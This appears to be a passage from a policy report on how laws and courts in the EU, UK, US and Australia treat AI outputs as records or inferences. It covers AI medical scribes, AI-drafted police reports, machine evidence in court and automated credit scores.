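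The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log should at least show when someone used the system, which database it checked, which data matched, and who verified the result. An entry might read "14.05, watchlist B, match with photograph 812, verified by two officers". This is a good record of what the software reported and who approved it, but it is still an inference that the person in the street is the person in photograph 812, even after the officers have approved the match.

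For other high-risk systems, somebody has to decide beforehand which events are relevant. If the visa system ranked documents, a useful log would record each document's score and the order in which the official saw them, so that an investigator could find out why nobody opened the payslip. Article 12 doesn't specify these details or require provenance labels.

Article 12 does not apply to systems outside the high-risk category. If the court's software changed "Kellner" to "Keller", and neither the court nor the provider had chosen to log such corrections, someone would have to listen to the recording to discover the change.

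## Medical-device rules, court evidence and credit scores

In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, advised hospitals that AI scribes which only produce transcripts were "likely not medical devices". Scribes that used generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify", according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, so their makers had to register them with the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. In July 2026 the MHRA decided that both kinds fall outside the device rules if the maker intends them only for paperwork and a clinician reviews the result.

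### Why summaries stopped being devices

The 2025 advice depended partly on how a scribe worked, because using generative AI moved it from one category to the other. The MHRA looks at a product's intended purpose, which it takes from the maker's instructions, labels and advertising. It holds that no particular technology determines whether a product is a medical device. A product is a device if its purpose is, for example, to diagnose, monitor or treat disease, and the MHRA regards writing up a conversation as administration.

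The MHRA compares this with software that reproduces medical texts in digital form. A doctor may use such a text to diagnose somebody, but that doesn't make the software diagnostic. The MHRA says the same about software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The first case is convincing, but in the second the MHRA assumes that summarising is like reproducing. A summary of the social worker's notes on Mr Jones might leave out his falls, which a digital copy would include.

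The exemption from medical-device rules covers a scribe that drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's existing records, and one that reminds the clinician about missing data. It doesn't cover an agent that saves its own notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product whose advertising implies the opposite. Sometimes inventing a diagnosis doesn't alone make a scribe a medical device, because the MHRA doesn't treat an unintended output as a new purpose. This is a workable way to classify products before anyone buys them, but it means that the exemption isn't evidence of what a scribe does in practice.

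In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objected that AI scribes are "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include. It also expects that clinicians and hospitals will bear more responsibility for mistakes. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, confirms that users must review and approve a scribe's output before relying on it for patient care.

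NHS England had previously required suppliers on its approved list to register their scribes as Class I devices. Registration probably didn't catch many scribes that leave things out, because an outside body has to certify only devices in Class IIa or above. But device makers must also monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. That duty would have helped protect patients, because scribes' errors mostly come to light in use. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has since begun to examine these tools in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*.

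In *The Inference Line*, Salazar proposes a different test for healthcare AI, based on whether a tool's output is a clinical inference. In Salazar's view, AI scribes, scheduling software and cameras that only track a patient's movements don't produce one. Tools that do produce one fall into two groups. In the first, a clinician makes every final decision. In the second, the tool acts by itself within limits a clinician has set, as a platform now used at several American hospitals does when it adjusts insulin doses between appointments.

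Salazar wants people to apply the test to the tool and ignore its marketing. This would give the same classification to the two scribes that the MHRA classifies differently because of one maker's advertising. The Royal College also objects to classification by marketing, but it classifies scribes the opposite way from Salazar. They disagree about whether choosing what to write down is a clinical inference. Roth and Ayers's analysis of psychiatric notes suggests that the answer varies within a single note, so any classification of a whole scribe will probably be wrong about part of what it writes.

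Australia's regulator, the TGA, focuses more on content. It doesn't count a scribe as a medical device if it is intended only for administrative work, such as recording and transcribing, and adds no clinical content that the health professional didn't explicitly state. Someone with the recording could check whether content had been added. A scribe designed to add "normal psychomotor activity" when nobody had mentioned movement would not meet this condition. A scribe that left out a patient's suicidal thoughts could still meet it, because the condition covers only additions.

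### Images, signals and recommendations in the United States

American law takes decision-support software out of the device rules if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or published guidelines.
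3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Separately, the law exempts software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays data. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to some of the FDA's examples.

| Software | FDA's position | Does the output go beyond the source? |
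|---|---|---|
| Displays a stored heart trace | Not a device | No |
| Works out a potassium level from a test instrument's signal | Device | No, if the instrument is calibrated |
| Ranks treatments for a heart condition already diagnosed | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Yes |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | Yes |
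| Does the same, but also analyses the scan | Device | Yes |

A distinction between recording and inference would reverse the second and third rows. Measuring potassium is about as close to recording as medicine gets, while ranking treatments requires judgement. The rows probably differ because a doctor can check a list of treatments against the diagnosis and the guidelines, but can't read a potassium level from an electrical signal by eye. Once regulated equipment has measured the level, other software can use it as ordinary medical information.

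The fourth criterion makes it a legal condition that doctors can check the software's reasoning, and the FDA considers whether they would have time to do so in practice. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the criterion. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours can't.

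The FDA's position has also become more permissive. In 2022 it treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA now chooses not to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate, but still doesn't say such software meets the criteria for not being a device, and could reverse that decision. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that risk scores that haven't been properly validated could harm patients.

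Scribes have no clear place in this scheme. The FDA has called some documentation software administrative, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency's view of the full range of such tools remains uncertain. An FDA discussion paper from August suggests that future rules for generative AI devices may depend mostly on the software's role. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper grades software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA paper proposes no policy change.

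The exemption for storing and displaying data comes closest to the idea of a record. The FDA's *Medical Device Data Systems* says that such products don't modify the data. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* adds that software that raises alarms, or moves some patients up a shared display, interprets the data and so isn't exempt. But an alarm that sounds whenever a heart rate passes 130 follows a rule that anyone could apply. Although the FDA counts the alarm as interpretation, it is a record when taken as a statement that the rate has passed 130. A better reason for regulating such alarms may be their role, since staff often have to act on them at once.

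The exemption also depends on what the software is for. A program meant only to convert files could change a 6 into an 8, as the Xerox copier did, and still have an exempt purpose.

### What hospitals may delete

The MHRA's exemption relies on clinicians to catch an AI scribe's mistakes. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that once clinicians have signed off a summary, the recording and transcript "could be deleted" unless the hospital needs them to monitor the tool. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* reported this more strongly, saying that hospitals should typically delete them. NHS England also suggests a script in which clinicians tell patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes.

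There are good privacy reasons for deleting the recordings. They capture things that don't belong in a medical record, such as a relative's illness or a quarrel at home, and a hospital that keeps thousands of them has to protect them all from theft. But a recording is the output that depends least on a model, and the output kept after it is deleted contains the most model judgement. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* describes audio as "a factual capture of a conversation" and warns that the transcript may be inaccurate.

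Suppose that a month after an appointment, a patient reads a letter saying they reported drinking heavily, and they deny having said so. If the doctor agrees, the hospital can correct the letter, and NHS England considers the patient's right to correction satisfied even though the audio has been deleted. If the doctor doesn't remember, nobody can establish what the patient said. A patient can stop the deletion by asking for a copy while the recording still exists, but most people wouldn't think to ask unless they already suspected a mistake.

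The exception for monitoring allows a compromise. If 5% of a scribe's notes contained a dangerous error, a hospital could usually estimate that rate to within about two percentage points by carefully checking a random sample of 500 recordings. It could keep that sample and delete the rest. The sample would help the hospital decide whether to go on using the scribe, but it wouldn't help a patient whose recording had been deleted. Keeping every recording for three months would help that patient, but would reduce everyone's privacy more.

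The BMJ Group reports that experts are concerned about AI scribes that discard sound classed as inessential before transcribing the rest. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* encourages buyers to ask whether a product cuts out interruptions or long silences, and whether its summaries are extractive (taken directly from the transcript) or abstractive (combining information into something new). An extractive summary can still leave out as much as an abstractive one.

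### AI-drafted police reports

American police forces have nearly the opposite problem. They usually keep the source, an officer's body-camera footage, but may lose what the software wrote. The best-known product, Axon's Draft One, turns the camera's audio into a draft report and leaves gaps for the officer to fill in.

In Heber City, Utah, AI software drafted a police report in which an officer turned into a frog, because Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The software had used the audio but mistook the film for a real event. An officer would notice that error before signing the report. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, gave a more worrying example in 2024, when they told police that they wouldn't accept AI-written narratives. An otherwise good report had mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene.

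When a mistake like that reaches the final report, it matters whether the software or the officer made it. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One didn't save its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. Reports must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Police must also keep a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclosure and a certificate of review, but doesn't require police to keep the first draft.

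Suppose a suspect says "I didn't take it", and the official report says that he admitted taking it. The footage would show that the report was wrong, but only the software's draft would show whether the software or the officer introduced the error. If the draft contains the same error, the software made it and the officer missed it; if the draft has the denial, the officer changed it.

Under the California law, a draft also doesn't count as the officer's own statement. This is fair, since the officer didn't write it, but it presumably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to argue that an officer who deleted a sentence from the draft had changed their story.

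A police report is supposed to contain what the officer saw and thought, including why they stopped somebody, and much of that isn't in the audio the AI drafts from. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in 2024 that reading an AI draft could alter an officer's memory, and that officers should record their own account first. If they don't, keeping the drafts can't show what they would have remembered without reading one.

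Axon offers an optional setting that puts obvious mistakes into drafts, which the officer has to remove before submitting the report. This tests whether the officer reads the draft, rather than testing the software. An officer who removes the mistakes has at least looked at the page, but might still miss a less obvious error, such as the name of a colleague who wasn't there.

### Machine readings and human witnesses

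The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives people accused of crimes the right to confront the witnesses against them. Prosecutors generally can't use a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to help prove facts at a trial, unless its author testifies. If the author is unavailable, prosecutors can still use the statement if the defence has already had a chance to question the author. Courts therefore have to decide who, if anyone, is the author of a machine's output.

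In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a laboratory analyst had tested a driver's blood and certified an alcohol level of 0.21. By the time of the trial, the analyst was on unpaid leave, so the prosecution called a colleague who hadn't seen the test. New Mexico's highest court allowed this, reasoning that the machine had produced the number and that the analyst was a "mere scrivener" who had copied it down.

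The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The analyst had also certified that the sample arrived sealed, that it was the driver's and that he had followed the procedure. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that copying a number wouldn't have been exempt anyway. One officer can't testify to a radar gun reading in place of the officer who wrote it down. In this report's terms, the number on the certificate was a record, but the defence could still question the person who made it, because people can misread results, cut corners or lie.

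Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that the case didn't involve a printout offered by itself. Lower courts have mostly held that raw machine output isn't a witness's statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth satellite image with a marker at coordinates near the Mexican border. The court said the marker wasn't a human assertion because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates, though it would have been one if a person had placed and labelled it. The court left possible machine errors to the rules on authenticating evidence.

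*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) closed a loophole in *Bullcoming*. An analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so another expert read her notes and gave what the prosecution called his independent opinion. Arizona's courts accepted that her notes only explained the basis for his opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed because his opinion had value only if her statements were true, so the jury was in effect relying on them. It sent the case back for the state court to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

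The Court's reasoning applies to any chain of outputs, such as an AI scribe's treatment plan that relies on an earlier guess by the same software about how the patient moved. But the constitutional right is to confront people. An analyst who correctly copies "0.21" may have to testify. Labeling a bang as "gunshot" takes a much larger inference, but when a classifier does it, no person has made a statement, so under the lower courts' approach the defendant may have nobody to confront. If an employee listens to the sound and confirms the label, that confirmation is probably a human statement.

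This is almost the reverse of the mechanism criterion, under which a model's involvement is the reason for suspicion. The rule made sense for instruments such as gas chromatographs, because the main risks lay in how people handled the sample and reported the result. With a learned model, much of the risk lies in the output itself, and cross-examining the operator may not reveal that risk.

### Enhanced video and proposed Rule 707

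Courts can also exclude evidence because the method behind it is unreliable. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that an editor had sharpened with commercial AI software. The editor didn't know what the software had been trained on.

A forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so at least 15 of every 16 pixels couldn't have come directly from the original. The added pixels aren't decisive by themselves, because ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, using a published formula that averages their neighbours. But the AI software added detail by a method that nobody in court could describe. Under the null-space account, that detail would belong to the unmeasured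 part of the picture.

The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts didn't generally accept the method, and because it showed what the model inferred should be there. He also worried that the jury would have to sit through a trial within the trial about how the software worked. The original video remained available. The ruling comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. But it addresses the added detail more directly than the EU's draft guidelines, which don't count image enhancement as evaluating evidence.

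In August 2025, a judicial advisory committee published proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would require American federal courts to apply the reliability test for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence. The rule would cover evidence that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would need to show that the evidence helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods that the machine has reliably applied to the case.

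For a "gunshot" label, this could mean showing how often the classifier mistakes fireworks for shots in a similar district. Asking about that error rate is much better than asking whether the label has a human author. The proposal exempts "simple scientific instruments", and the committee's note gives a mercury thermometer as an example but doesn't define "simple". A phone's speech recogniser, for instance, is simple to use but hard to examine. If a party called an expert who merely endorsed the software's output, the ordinary expert rule would apply instead.

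The Justice Department's representative cast the advisory committee's only vote against publishing the proposal. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and on the judiciary's normal timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

### When a score is the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score can be such a decision when the company that calculates it doesn't lend money.

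The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. The applicant asked how the score worked, and SCHUFA explained it in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have no effective protection. The lender could say that an employee had made the decision. Only SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would know how it worked, and SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision.

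The MHRA and the Court both classify an output by its role. The MHRA determines that role mainly from what a maker says its product is for, whereas the Court looked at what the recipients did with the score. The Court's approach is harder to evade through marketing but also harder to apply in advance, because the same score of 580 can be a decision at a bank that follows it automatically and information at one that doesn't.

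Austria's highest administrative court applied the ruling outside lending within weeks. The country's employment service had developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into groups by their estimated chance of finding work, while advisers formally decided what help each person got. The court sent the case back to have it examined more closely how far the scores determined those decisions. In Germany, some courts have rejected claims against SCHUFA because the claimant couldn't show that a particular lender had relied heavily on the score. This burden of proof is a serious weakness in practice, because the lender usually holds the evidence.

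A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. Such an explanation describes source dependence. It can show a customer that one unpaid bill lowered her score, but not that people with unpaid bills are likely to default on a phone contract.

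In 2025, SCHUFA announced a simpler score with twelve criteria that consumers can see. This lets consumers check the arithmetic, but a bank that always follows the score still draws strongly on it.

NHS England's guidance says that the rights on automated decisions don't apply to AI scribes, because scribes don't make decisions about care. The EU Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA about its credit scores. That ruling doesn't bind British courts, and most of a clinical note is unlike a credit score. But some scribes also draft a treatment plan. To find out whether doctors draw strongly on those drafts, a hospital would have to keep them and count how often doctors change them.
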